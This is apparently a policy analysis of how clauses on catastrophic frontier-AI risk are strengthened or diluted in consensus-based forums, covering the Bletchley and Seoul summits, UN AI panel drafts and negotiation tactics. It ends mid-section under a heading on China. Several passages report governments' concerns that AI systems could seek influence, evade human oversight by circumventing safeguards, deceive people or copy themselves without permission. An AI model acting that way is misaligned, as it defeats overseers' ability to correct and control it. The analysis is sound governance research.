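# Broad agendas and catastrophic risk in international AI forums that decide by consensus

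## Which forums and which risks are at issue?

Governments negotiate joint texts about artificial intelligence in several international forums, including a series of AI summits that began in 2023, the United Nations General Assembly, UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture) and the G7 group of wealthy democracies. These forums work largely by consensus, which means a text passes when no government objects. Most of them also cover many subjects, from jobs and energy to human rights and development. One of those subjects is the risk that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) could cause harm on a very large scale.

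Governments wrote about that danger very differently in 2023 and in 2026. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a text that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In February 2026, a much larger group endorsed a declaration at the fourth summit in the same series, in New Delhi. That text, published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), contains neither the word "risk" nor "safety". A change of signatories does not explain the difference, since 27 of the 29 Bletchley participants, including China, the UK and the US, also appear on the embassy's list of endorsers. Only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing.

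### Four families of forum

| Forum | Membership | Who sets the agenda | How texts pass | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | No fixed membership: 28 countries and the EU in 2023, 91 countries and organisations in 2026 | The host government | Each government decides whether to endorse | Voluntary |
| UN General Assembly and its AI bodies | 193 states | Yearly agenda items for the Assembly; two co-chairs for its AI dialogue | Usually without a vote; any state can ask for one | Recommendations |
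| UNESCO | 193 states in 2021 | Its Director-General launched the work on AI ethics; states negotiated the text | A majority suffices for a recommendation | Non-binding, with some duties of procedure |
| G7 | Seven states, with the EU taking part | The country that holds the yearly presidency | Agreement among the members | Political commitments only |

The summits are the newest and most loosely structured group of forums. Bletchley came first, followed by Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025 (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). New Delhi was the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Each host has had wide freedom over the programme. The UK announced five objectives two months ahead (UK government, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023), and four of them concerned the risks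 or safety of frontier AI. France chose five workstreams for Paris: public goods, the labour market, culture, global governance, and "trust, safety and security" (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2025). India arranged its summit around seven pillars, one of them on trustworthy systems.

The host of a summit can also publish a declaration without the governments that object to it, which sets it apart from a UN text. The US and the UK declined to endorse the Paris declaration, as Anda Bologa of CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis (2026), recalls. The Council of the EU's copy of the revised *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which delegations received nine days before the New Delhi summit, ends with blank spaces for the endorsers. A host that wants the largest AI powers to endorse still has good reason to avoid wording they would refuse, so the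 summits come close to consensus without requiring it. Counts of the New Delhi endorsers vary because 88 countries and organisations had endorsed by 21 February and three more joined later, as Construction World reported in *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact* (2026).

The General Assembly usually decides by consensus, but one state's objection cannot block a resolution. The UN guide *How Decisions are Made at the UN* estimates that the Assembly adopts about 80% of its resolutions by consensus, and explains that states are more likely to carry out a recommendation if they accepted its text. In August 2025 the Assembly adopted its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) without a vote, creating two bodies that deal only with civilian AI: a scientific panel of 40 experts, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance among governments, companies, researchers and civil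 society. Six months later the US demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members, who were appointed by 117 votes to 2, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

UNESCO's main AI text is its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Director-General Audrey Azoulay launched the project in 2018, and it involved hundreds of experts and long negotiations among states (India Education Diary, *UNESCO member states adopt the first ever global agreement*, 2021). The General Conference, in which all members sit, adopted the text on 23 November 2021. It is non-binding (AlgorithmWatch, *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, 2021), but the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational Scientific and Cultural Organization* requires every member to submit a recommendation to its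 own authorities within a year. Azoulay said UNESCO would also ask states to report regularly on their progress (UN News, 2021).

The G7 has the fewest members and the least formal structure. It has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat, according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *France's action in the G7*. The country in the chair organises the meetings and decides whom else to invite. It also "defines the political guidelines" for the year, according to the French presidency's description, reproduced by Climate Diplomacy. As chair in 2023, Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a set of principles and a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI.

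### What counts as a severe risk

Severe, or catastrophic, risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale. Writers usually divide it by cause. Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, such as by making a biological weapon or attacking a country's electricity supply. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. A large-scale accident can happen without a malicious user or a system with aims of its own, for instance if many hospitals rely on the same model and it fails in all of them on the same day.

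Governments have not given these causes equal attention. In their declaration, the Bletchley participants named misuse and problems of control, and expressed special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Accidents appear mainly in the UK government's summary of the talks, which includes standards for how often a system may fail and an off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure among the ideas for later discussion. The same summary lists sudden leaps in capability, along with misuse and loss of control, as pressing concerns. The threefold division is therefore a convenient way to sort clauses, and no forum has formally adopted it.

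Bias, invasion of privacy, mass surveillance and job losses fall outside the definition. These harms can be grave and are already happening, but a text can discuss them all at length without addressing the possibility of a catastrophe. The boundary is not always clear, since the Bletchley participants also feared that frontier systems would amplify disinformation. They disagreed about which dangers should come first, and noted that addressing frontier risks and addressing existing harms were "not mutually exclusive".

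### Breadth, consensus and non-binding texts

Agenda breadth is the number and variety of subjects that one forum or text covers. It is distinct from the number of participants. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, a standard work on why states build institutions as they do, separate membership (who belongs) from scope (which issues the institution covers). The G7 has a small, fixed membership but a broad agenda. Its leaders went to Evian in June 2026 to discuss wars in Ukraine and Iran, global economic imbalances and AI (Malay Mail, 2026).

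In the AI forums, the agenda and the number of participants have often grown together, because new participants bring the subjects they care about. When the Assembly appointed its AI panel, China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Capacity-building is help for countries to acquire the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Uruguay, speaking for the large bloc of developing countries known as the Group of 77 and China, called for their fair inclusion in AI governance. If a severe-risk clause disappears from a text after both the agenda and the number of participants have grown, it is hard to tell why. The added subjects may have displaced it, or one of the added governments may have refused it, which could have happened even with a single item on the agenda. Bologa points to a third factor to explain the 91 endorsements in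 New Delhi. She argues that so many governments signed because the text created no hard expectations on testing, disclosure or liability.

Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, define consensus as the absence of objection and distinguish it from unanimity. A government can let a text pass and record its reservations in a statement, or "dissociate" itself from particular paragraphs. Their examples include the Pact for the Future of September 2024, a wide-ranging UN text whose annex, the Global Digital Compact, contained the decision to create the AI panel. Russia proposed an amendment and announced that it would distance itself from the consensus if the amendment failed. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment, and then adopted the Pact without a vote. When negotiators draft later texts, they like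 to reuse "agreed language" from earlier ones, but Ebo and Prizeman observe that they are less likely to treat a passage as agreed language if a state has dissociated itself from it.

None of the texts in the table is a treaty. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes the summits' products as "voluntary outcomes". The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing international law, is working on a more exact account of such documents. Its drafting committee provisionally defined a non-legally binding agreement as a written one that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law, according to its chair's statement to the Commission (Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*). The words "as such" matter because lawyers may still use a non-binding text to interpret a treaty, and a participant's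 domestic law may make it binding at home.

### A scale for the strength of a provision

A severe-risk provision is any clause that names a severe risk, promises action on it or sets up a body to deal with it. Grading these clauses from 0 to 4 makes them easier to compare across forums and years. The example sentences are invented.

| Level | What the text contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
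| 0 | No severe risk | "We will work together so that all countries share in the benefits of AI." |
| 1 | A mention | "We recognise that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm." |
| 2 | A specific description | "Advanced AI could help small groups to make biological weapons, or could escape human control." |
| 3 | A promise of action | "We will test the most capable models for these dangers before their release." |
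| 4 | A standing body or procedure | "We establish an office that will carry out these tests and report to us every year." |

A text receives the level of its strongest clause. Dilution is a drop in level between two drafts of one text or between successive texts. Creating a new body counts as level 4 only if the body's founding mandate includes severe risk. The resolution of August 2025, for example, created a standing scientific panel, but the panel's mandate covers the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI in general and names no severe risk, so the resolution by itself remains at level 0. The panel's experts may still address severe risk, but that would be a feature of their reports, not of the resolution.

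The levels are ranks, and the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 3 to 4, so averages would mean little. Koremenos and colleagues warn that it is misleading to call institutions "stronger" or "weaker" on a single measure, because this merges several features into one. Their warning applies to this scale, which grades only wording. It leaves out how many governments accepted the words, how firmly they meant them and whether anyone acted on them.

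Counting words is a quick way to compare the texts. The body of the Bletchley Declaration contains "risk" or "risks" 18 times and "safety" 12 times, while New Delhi's contains neither, a gap too large to be chance. But a count cannot separate kinds of risk, and about seven of the 18 instances at Bletchley refer to AI risks in general or to problems such as deceptive content. A count also misses synonyms. New Delhi's endorsers wrote of "potential security aspects", and only reading the passage can settle what they meant. Finally, a count of the final text doesn't show when the words were left out. The draft that delegations received on 10 February 2026 already lacked both, so whatever kept them out happened before the summit opened.

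### Two rival claims

Much else changed along with the agenda. Every summit had a new host, the guest list roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, and the US and the UK both changed governments. Any of these changes could have altered the wording, so they are alternative explanations to two opposing claims about the agenda's effect.

The crowding-out claim is that broad agendas push out provisions on severe risks, because negotiators have limited time and bargaining effort and spend them on subjects that more governments care about. If so, a forum with fewer subjects would have kept stronger language on severe risks for longer.

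According to the coalition claim, broad agendas allow issue linkage, in which governments combine separate subjects in one package. A country with little interest in frontier AI can then accept a severe-risk provision in return for something else, such as computing power or training. The claim is also that provisions adopted this way last longer, because more governments would lose something if the package collapsed.

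## How does a sentence about severe risk get into a consensus text, and how is it lost?

To test either claim, it helps to know who can add, change or delete a sentence during a negotiation. The General Assembly's resolution on the AI panel is a good example, because the UN published most of its drafts between February and August 2025. AI summits follow a looser version of the same steps.

### From first draft to adoption

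In the Assembly, one government usually writes the first draft of a resolution, according to a handbook by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs. The Assembly's President can also appoint ambassadors as facilitators to lead the talks. Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain were the facilitators for the AI panel. They consulted governments in January and February, published an outline on 28 February and issued a "zero draft" on 19 March, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. At a summit, the host takes the lead. Whoever writes the first draft has a large advantage, because a sentence already in the text stays unless somebody objects, while adding one requires a government to propose it and persuade the others.

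Delegations then go through the draft together in "readings". The chair takes one passage at a time, according to the United Nations guide *Drafting Resolutions*. If nobody proposes a change, the passage is provisionally agreed, since many delegates cannot approve any part until they have seen the whole. If delegations cannot settle a dispute within a reasonable time, they put the words in square brackets and move on. The next reading deals only with the brackets, and a strong convention discourages anyone from reopening the rest. This shifts power to objectors, because a single delegation can bracket a sentence on severe risk and wait, while the sentence's supporters must decide how much time and goodwill to spend on removing the brackets.

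The facilitators regain influence when they write a revised draft, because they choose among the competing proposals. The AI resolution went through five readings before its first revision in May. The second revision came with a letter of 4 June in which Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) told delegations that the talks were entering their "final stage". Two more revisions followed over the next six weeks.

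Talks often close with a silence procedure, in which the facilitators circulate a text that counts as agreed if no government objects by a deadline. On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández gave delegations until 1 p.m. the next day. The procedure lets a hesitant government accept a text by doing nothing, but it also gives every government a last chance to stop it. The facilitators of the Global Digital Compact tried it in July 2024 with a deadline four days away, according to ICANN's *Internet Governance and the Global Digital Compact* (2024). Global Radar's *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024) reported that the European Union and the Group of 77 were among those that "broke the silence". The next revision failed in the same way in August, and Surasky (2024) lists Syria, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, Nicaragua and India as the sources of disagreement. A government may break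 silence over a single passage, as the US did in 2020 over a passage on climate in a declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary, according to The Hindu's *UN declaration delayed over climate text*.

When a resolution reaches the Assembly, a government that objects cannot be sure that the others will give way, because they can still vote on the whole text or on a single paragraph. Governments that let a text pass can also explain their position, as Iraq did for the Group of 77 and China when the Assembly adopted the AI resolution (United Nations meeting record). At a summit, governments that dislike the final text can only withhold their endorsement.

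### How a clause loses strength

Negotiators often begin weakening a sentence by changing its verb. According to Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available*, governments were to "support" the Secretary-General's call for a UN advisory service on digital human rights in the first revision. In the second, they would only "take note" of the UN human rights office's efforts in this area, including the service. Diplomats take the difference seriously. The best-known example of taking note, according to Duvic-Paoli, Madariaga and colleagues (2024) in *Guide to climate negotiations terminology*, is the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, which the UN climate conference "took note of" but did not adopt.

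The same dispute arose over a scientific warning at the 2018 climate talks in Katowice. Almost 200 countries were discussing a report on global warming of 1.5°C by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science* reported that the US, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait blocked the others from "welcoming" it. The US State Department was willing to "note" the report, but argued that welcoming it "would denote endorsement" (NZ Herald). A strong verb can also introduce a weak request. Duvic-Paoli and colleagues explain that "decides" is the most forceful word available to a climate conference, yet in 2013 one conference used it only to invite countries to prepare their climate plans.

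Drafters can also replace a specific task with a general one. In the February outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the AI panel was to scan the horizon and offer "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies". The zero draft, which ICC (2025), an international business group, reprinted with its comments, replaced the early warnings with "timely and adaptive outputs". The panel was still to assess AI's "capabilities", but that word was gone by the second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), which also confined the panel to "existing research". ICC had asked for a limit of that kind, but its proposed wording kept "capabilities", so its lobbying doesn't explain why that word was deleted.

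Nobody may have objected to the phrase about early warnings. The facilitators had presented the outline as a summary of consultations, not necessarily as proposed wording, so the phrase may have been lost because nobody argued for including it. Its loss matters because warnings about new capabilities would be among the most useful things a scientific panel could offer on severe risk. The change does not show on the strength scale, though, because every version of the mandate is at level 0.

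Limiting phrases leave a promise in place but give governments a way around it. Under the Paris Agreement, each country "shall, as appropriate," plan for adaptation to climate change, and each decides what is appropriate. "Within existing resources", which appears in the AI resolution, means UN staff must do the work without new money. Delegates bargain over which words such a phrase applies to. At a UN meeting on drug policy in March 2025, Finland proposed that "on a voluntary basis" apply to countries' contributions to a new data repository and not to its creation, and Singapore agreed, according to notes in CND Blog's *Committee of the Whole* (2025). A small substitution can also prevent consensus. In an older UN negotiation, one delegation refused to join the consensus after "taking into account" replaced "consistent with" in a draft article.

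The third revision of the United Nations AI resolution described the resolution as focusing on AI "in the non-military domain". The fourth revision extended this restriction to all activities of the panel and the Dialogue, which keeps the use of AI in weapons or nuclear command outside the panel's work.

That restriction is in the preamble, which opens a resolution and gives its background and reasons. The numbered operative paragraphs after it contain the decisions. Duvic-Paoli and colleagues explain that a preamble can guide the interpretation of unclear passages but creates no obligations by itself, and that the operative part prevails if the two conflict. Negotiators can therefore use the preamble for wording that some governments want and others will not act on. For instance, the Paris Agreement refers to countries' human rights obligations in its preamble. If negotiators moved a promise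 to test dangerous models into a preamble and reworded it to recognize that such tests matter, the subject would remain but the text would fall from level 3 to level 1 or 2.

Deleting a sentence is the simplest way to remove it from a text and the hardest to detect afterwards, because the deletion is visible only in the drafts. Digital Watch's comparison shows that, between the first and second revisions of the Global Digital Compact, the drafters cut a passage asking the scientific panel to contribute to common assessment methods and to "mitigation measures".

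Revision does not always weaken a text. The Compact's zero draft, published in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, spoke of risks from digital technologies in general. By the third revision, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), governments were to recognise "new risks for humanity" from emerging technologies. In the AI resolution, the plans for a follow-up to the yearly Dialogue grew more ambitious in June and less so by August:

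| Version, 2025 | The panel's task | What should follow from the Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Outline, 28 February | Assess opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks; offer early warnings | Non-binding outputs |
| Zero draft, 19 March | Assess opportunities, risks, capabilities and impacts | A summary by the co-chairs |
| Second revision, 4 June | Synthesise existing research on opportunities, risks and impacts | A chapter on AI governance in the 2027 review of the Compact |
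| Third revision, 24 June | As in the second revision | A separate resolution on AI governance |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | As in the second revision | Negotiations on a declaration |
| Adopted text, 26 August | As in the second revision | Consultations on "common understandings" |

The text in the last row differs from the July text that the facilitators had called their "final draft", so the silence deadline did not end the bargaining. Supporters of a severe-risk clause would have had an obvious place to propose it in a negotiated resolution or declaration. The UN General Assembly agreed only to consultations, where their chance to propose one is less certain.

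### The law of the least ambitious program

The political scientist Arild Underdal offered a general explanation of weak agreements in a 1980 book on fisheries management in the North-East Atlantic. According to his "law of the least ambitious program", if a measure needs the agreement of all significant parties, and they judge it only on its own merits, cooperation will be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Hovi and Sprinz quote this line in their 2006 critique, *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*. Underdal also assumed that governments choose rationally among the consequences they expect, and care only about their own gains and losses.

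He later narrowed the first condition. Only a "pivotal" party, one the others cannot do without, has a veto in practice. Hovi and Sprinz point out that even a superpower may not be pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol on climate change entered into force after the US had repudiated it. The law still applies to much of international politics. Consensus or unanimity was the working rule in 79% of cases in a database of environmental agreements that they cite.

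Suppose five states are negotiating a single clause on severe risk. Each will accept any level on the 0-to-4 scale up to its own limit, which is 4 for states A and B, 3 for C, 2 for D and 1 for E.

| Level of the clause | States that accept it | Number of signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | 5 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | 4 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 3 |
| 4 | A, B | 2 |

Consensus yields level 1, because E refuses anything stronger. A simple majority needs three votes and could yield level 3. A two-thirds majority needs four votes and could yield only level 2. States A, B and C could also sign a separate level 3 text outside the forum, with three signatures instead of five. Whether the stronger text is worth losing two signatures depends on which states don't sign. If most frontier AI companies are based in E, a promise by A, B and C to test the most capable models would cover few of those models.

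Consensus produces a weak clause in this example even though it involves only one subject. If a sixth state joins, the lowest limit can stay the same or fall, but it cannot rise, whatever happens to the agenda. The law is also little help in comparing broad texts with narrow ones. Hovi and Sprinz count both more issues and stricter rules as more ambitious, and they admit that it may be unclear how a programme with more issues ranks against one with stricter rules.

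### How reluctant states can accept more

Underdal recognised that arguments, pressure and side payments can move a reluctant party. A side payment is a benefit that one government gives another in return for its agreement. It may be a concession on a different subject, which is the issue linkage at the centre of the coalition claim. Hovi and Sprinz cite the European Community's negotiations in the 1980s on pollution from large combustion plants, which required unanimity. The UK wanted the weakest limits. Other governments compensated its allies until it was isolated, and it then made concessions. In the five-state example, an offer of computing power might raise E's limit from 1 to 3. Consensus would then yield only level 2, because D would still refuse anything higher. To get beyond that, the willing states would have to offer D something as well.

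An exemption is an easier way to get E's agreement. E might accept a level 3 clause that applies only to states "in a position to do so", or one that leaves out military systems. All five would then sign, but their commitments would differ.

Vague wording works in a similar way, and United Nations editors accept that "constructive ambiguity" is sometimes intentional. If the clause promised tests "as appropriate", E could sign it and later decide that no test was appropriate. The text would reach level 3 with five signatures, but E would have given up almost nothing.

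The order of decisions also matters, which gives the chair some influence. Hovi and Sprinz imagine two states that both prefer either of two proposals to no agreement. If the weaker proposal comes up first, the more ambitious state can reject it, because the reluctant state will then accept the stronger one rather than get nothing. If the stronger proposal comes up first, the reluctant state can reject it and wait for the weaker one. The order can only affect which proposal is adopted among those both states would accept, so no order would bring E past level 1.

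### Why agreed language protects summit texts poorly

Once governments have adopted a clause, it becomes agreed language, which can shift the advantage to its supporters. The Swiss handbook describes such wording as the usual fallback when delegations cannot agree on anything new. Most Assembly resolutions also recur every year or every few years. UN editors tell delegates to start from the final version of the previous text, and the handbook encourages them to mark their changes. A government that wants to drop a severe-risk clause from a recurring resolution must therefore propose the deletion openly and defend it.

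The protection for earlier wording depends on how it was adopted and by which body. Language that passed by consensus carries more weight than language that passed by a vote, according to the handbook, and language from a smaller subsidiary body has less standing than the Assembly's own. The protection applies to any wording governments once accepted, not just warnings about risk. Surasky reports that during the 2024 talks on the Global Digital Compact, objectors demanded the return of earlier wording on technology companies' respect for national laws.

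According to Hovi and Sprinz, an adopted measure is hard to remove if it stays in force until everyone agrees to end it, because the veto then passes from the least enthusiastic party to the most enthusiastic one. For example, any permanent member of the Security Council could have blocked the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but afterwards any of them could block their removal. Supporters have no such power if governments go back to acting alone when talks fail.

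AI summits protect earlier wording even less than a recurring UN resolution does. Each declaration is a new document, so a host can leave out an earlier clause without asking anyone to repeal it. Newcomers never accepted the old wording. No permanent secretariat keeps a master text or reminds the next host of it, although there are proposals to create one. Shared hosting has provided some continuity. ICC's list of the summits shows that the UK held the first and co-hosted the second with South Korea, while India co-hosted the third with France and then held the fourth. But the second and third summits had no host in common, so a government that wanted to carry a clause from Seoul to Paris had to persuade new hosts to include it.

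## What did governments agree about frontier risk at Bletchley and Seoul?

The UK had no earlier declaration to build on when it planned the first summit, so it was free to choose the subject and chose a narrow one. Officials wanted to concentrate on misuse of frontier AI and loss of control over it, according to the UK government's introductory guide, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). They acknowledged the wider risks of bias, misinformation and mass automation, but thought existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle them. They planned for about 100 participants, to keep the discussion "small and focused".

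Bletchley combined a narrow agenda with a varied guest list. Nine of the countries attending were outside the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, three groups already discussing AI, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. China was the most contentious of the nine. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that some Conservative politicians opposed inviting it, but Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's team felt that an agreement without China would mean far less.

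### What the critics wanted and what they got

Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 civil society groups, unions and experts told Sunak in an open letter that it was a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote risks. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) names Amnesty International, Mozilla and the largest US union federation among the signatories. Cantwell-Corn's organisation helped to coordinate the letter. The signatories wrote about people who lose a job because of an algorithm or get an unfair loan decision because of their postcode, and argued that tackling such harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks.

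Other critics objected to the concept of frontier AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned that a definition based mainly on extreme risks would leave every existing AI system outside international governance. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reports that some suspected this suited AI companies, which could then sell their current products without regulation.

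One participating government, the United States, made a similar complaint. In a London speech on the summit's first day, Vice President Kamala Harris described a patient who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and asked whether that was not "existential for him". But a White House official's summary, archived by The American Presidency Project (2023), describes her aim as addressing the "full spectrum of risk", from potential catastrophes to discrimination.

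The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration acknowledged these critics' concerns but made few specific promises. They listed human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy among issues they considered "critically important" and urgent. They welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity, and they resolved in general terms to cooperate on "the broad range of risks". But both items on their agenda for future work concerned frontier safety. *After the Summit* (2023) notes that the signatories openly recognised shared concerns outside the scope of their resolutions.

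The open letter can't have prompted these passages, because officials had aimed to settle the wording by 25 October, five days before the letter was released. Earlier criticism may have prompted them, or governments may have asked for them. At the summit, the UK, Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and other partners also announced an £80 million programme for AI in Africa. This may have been a side payment to developing countries, but there is no evidence that any government made its signature depend on it.

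### How the warning changed in drafting

Part of a draft dated 16 October leaked to Bloomberg. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable of catastrophic harm* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quotes that draft and the papers circulated with it, and the left-hand column below comes from those quotations.

| Subject | October draft and papers | Final declaration |
|---|---|---|
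| AI in general | "must be" safe and responsible | "should be" safe and responsible |
| Source of catastrophic harm | the "most dangerous capabilities" | the "most significant capabilities" |
| Weight given to misuse and control | the "most significant" frontier risks | "substantial risks may arise" |
| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
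| Systems whose developers bear special responsibility | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |

Most of these changes soften the text, and the word "dangerous" does not appear in the declaration. One change strengthened it, replacing "significant, even catastrophic, harm" with "serious, even catastrophic, harm". These changes do not affect the rating on the strength scale, because the text still includes misuse, loss of control and plans for joint work.

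It is unclear who asked for the softer wording. The European Commission probably did not, since Milligan and Deutsch reported that it wanted attention to both cyberattacks and loss of control. A cautious drafter might also have cut the phrase about AI systems seeking influence because it attributes intentions to software. The summit had a narrow agenda, so competition from other subjects is a poor explanation for the change. A reluctant participant, as in Underdal's law, is a more likely explanation.

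### What the signatories promised at Bletchley

The signatories said they were concerned about frontier AI partly because nobody fully understood what the models could do. They placed "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems, and named testing and evaluation as ways to meet it. They did not specify a test, a standard for passing it or a consequence for failing. They encouraged companies to be open, to the degree that suited the context, about their plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities, but did not mention submitting models to anyone. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* therefore overstates the declaration when it describes it as a call on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing.

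The wording is firmer where governments make promises to each other. The signatories "resolve" to intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, bring in more countries and support an international network of scientific research on frontier safety. They would identify and understand the risks and, "as appropriate", act on them. Each government would still make its own policies, which might differ according to national circumstances.

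These promises put the declaration at level 3. The research network does not raise it to level 4, because the signatories did not give the network an office or a task with a schedule. They looked forward to meeting again in 2024, but did not make the summits a permanent institution.

On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies went further on testing. The governments were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the chair, the governments recognised their "increasing role" in seeing that frontier models from their own countries are evaluated externally before and after release. They planned to invest in testing and to share results, when safe, with other countries where a model would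 be available. The tests were to cover "critical" risks to national security and public safety, so this statement also reaches level 3.

### What participants discussed but left out

The discussion at Bletchley ranged well beyond the declaration. In its chair's summary, the UK government listed eight "more ambitious policies" for later summits to take up. Several participants expected that companies' voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Other suggestions were that governments should presume a model dangerous until proven safe, perhaps only above a certain level of capability, and that they should test models early in training. The list also included election interference and fair access to AI's benefits, which went beyond the limits the UK had set for the discussion.

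Participants in a roundtable on loss of control used the starkest language. They thought that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule out such a risk from future systems, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). They raised the possibility of restricting frontier development, or "potentially even a pause" in some of it. Participants in another roundtable, on AI's effects on society, described the threat that AI already posed to democracy, human rights and equality as "existential".

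The absence of these ideas from the declaration is weak evidence that governments rejected them. Companies, academics and campaigners took part in the roundtables, and the UK did not record who proposed what. Governments had also negotiated most of the declaration before the discussions began. The summaries show which ideas participants discussed, but the UK published the summaries as chair, and no government had to accept their wording.

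### Four texts from Seoul

The second summit took place on 21 and 22 May 2024. In his opening speech, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol said that it would expand the discussion to "innovation and inclusivity". CSIS saw some merit in the criticism that the extra topics diluted what had made the first summit unique. The summit produced three texts by governments and one by companies. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reproduces the three government texts.

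On the first day, leaders from the same ten countries and the EU that had joined the testing statement at Bletchley agreed on the Seoul Declaration. They described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals" and recognised that organisations that develop or deploy frontier AI have a particular responsibility. They also supported the spread of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test and study AI models. But they did not mention catastrophe, weapons or loss of control. The declaration is therefore at level 0, or level 1 if its passing reference to the companies' safety commitments counts as a mention of severe risk.

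The same leaders annexed a Statement of Intent on AI safety science. They hoped to develop an international network whose members might share information about models' risks, monitor safety incidents and design evaluations together. The annex is also at level 0 because it covers AI safety in general, although scientists in such a network could well study severe risks.

Also on the first day, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models.

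On the second day, ministers agreed on the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The ten countries and the EU backed it, along with Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. That brought the total to 27 countries and the EU, one country fewer than at Bletchley. Brazil, China and Ireland, which had joined the Bletchley declaration, did not join this one, and Mexico and New Zealand were new.

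In Seoul, ministers described severe risks in more detail than governments had at Bletchley, where they expressed concern about "biotechnology" and "issues of control". The ministers recognised that a model might meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. They also said a system could escape human oversight by getting around its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They acknowledged the need to prevent both misuse and "misalignment", the mismatch between a system's behaviour and what people intend.

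The new statement was weaker in other ways. Ministers wrote of "severe" risks but never of "catastrophic" harm. The severe risks they described did not include cyberattacks, which had been an area of special concern at Bletchley.

### The promise to identify thresholds

The ministers' main promise was to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". For example, a model able to guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent would cross such a threshold even if it normally refused to do so, because the threshold applies to the risk before safeguards reduce it. Ministers also planned to define which capabilities could pose severe risks, and to work on both tasks with companies, researchers and civil society.

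The ministers wanted proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, which gave them less than nine months. They could keep their promise in full without adopting a single threshold, because they said only that they "plan" to collaborate and have the "ambition" of developing proposals "for consideration". They did not appoint a chair or a working group to write the proposals.

Some descriptions made the promise sound stronger. The UK government announced in a press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, that countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* treats agreement on how to respond at each threshold as part of the same next step. But the ministers promised nothing about responses, such as delaying or forbidding the release of a model that crossed a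 threshold, and without some such consequence a threshold is only a measurement. Even so, developing shared thresholds was a more definite task than any in the Bletchley Declaration, and it had a date by which others could check on progress. The ministerial statement is clearly at level 3.

### Which texts China signed

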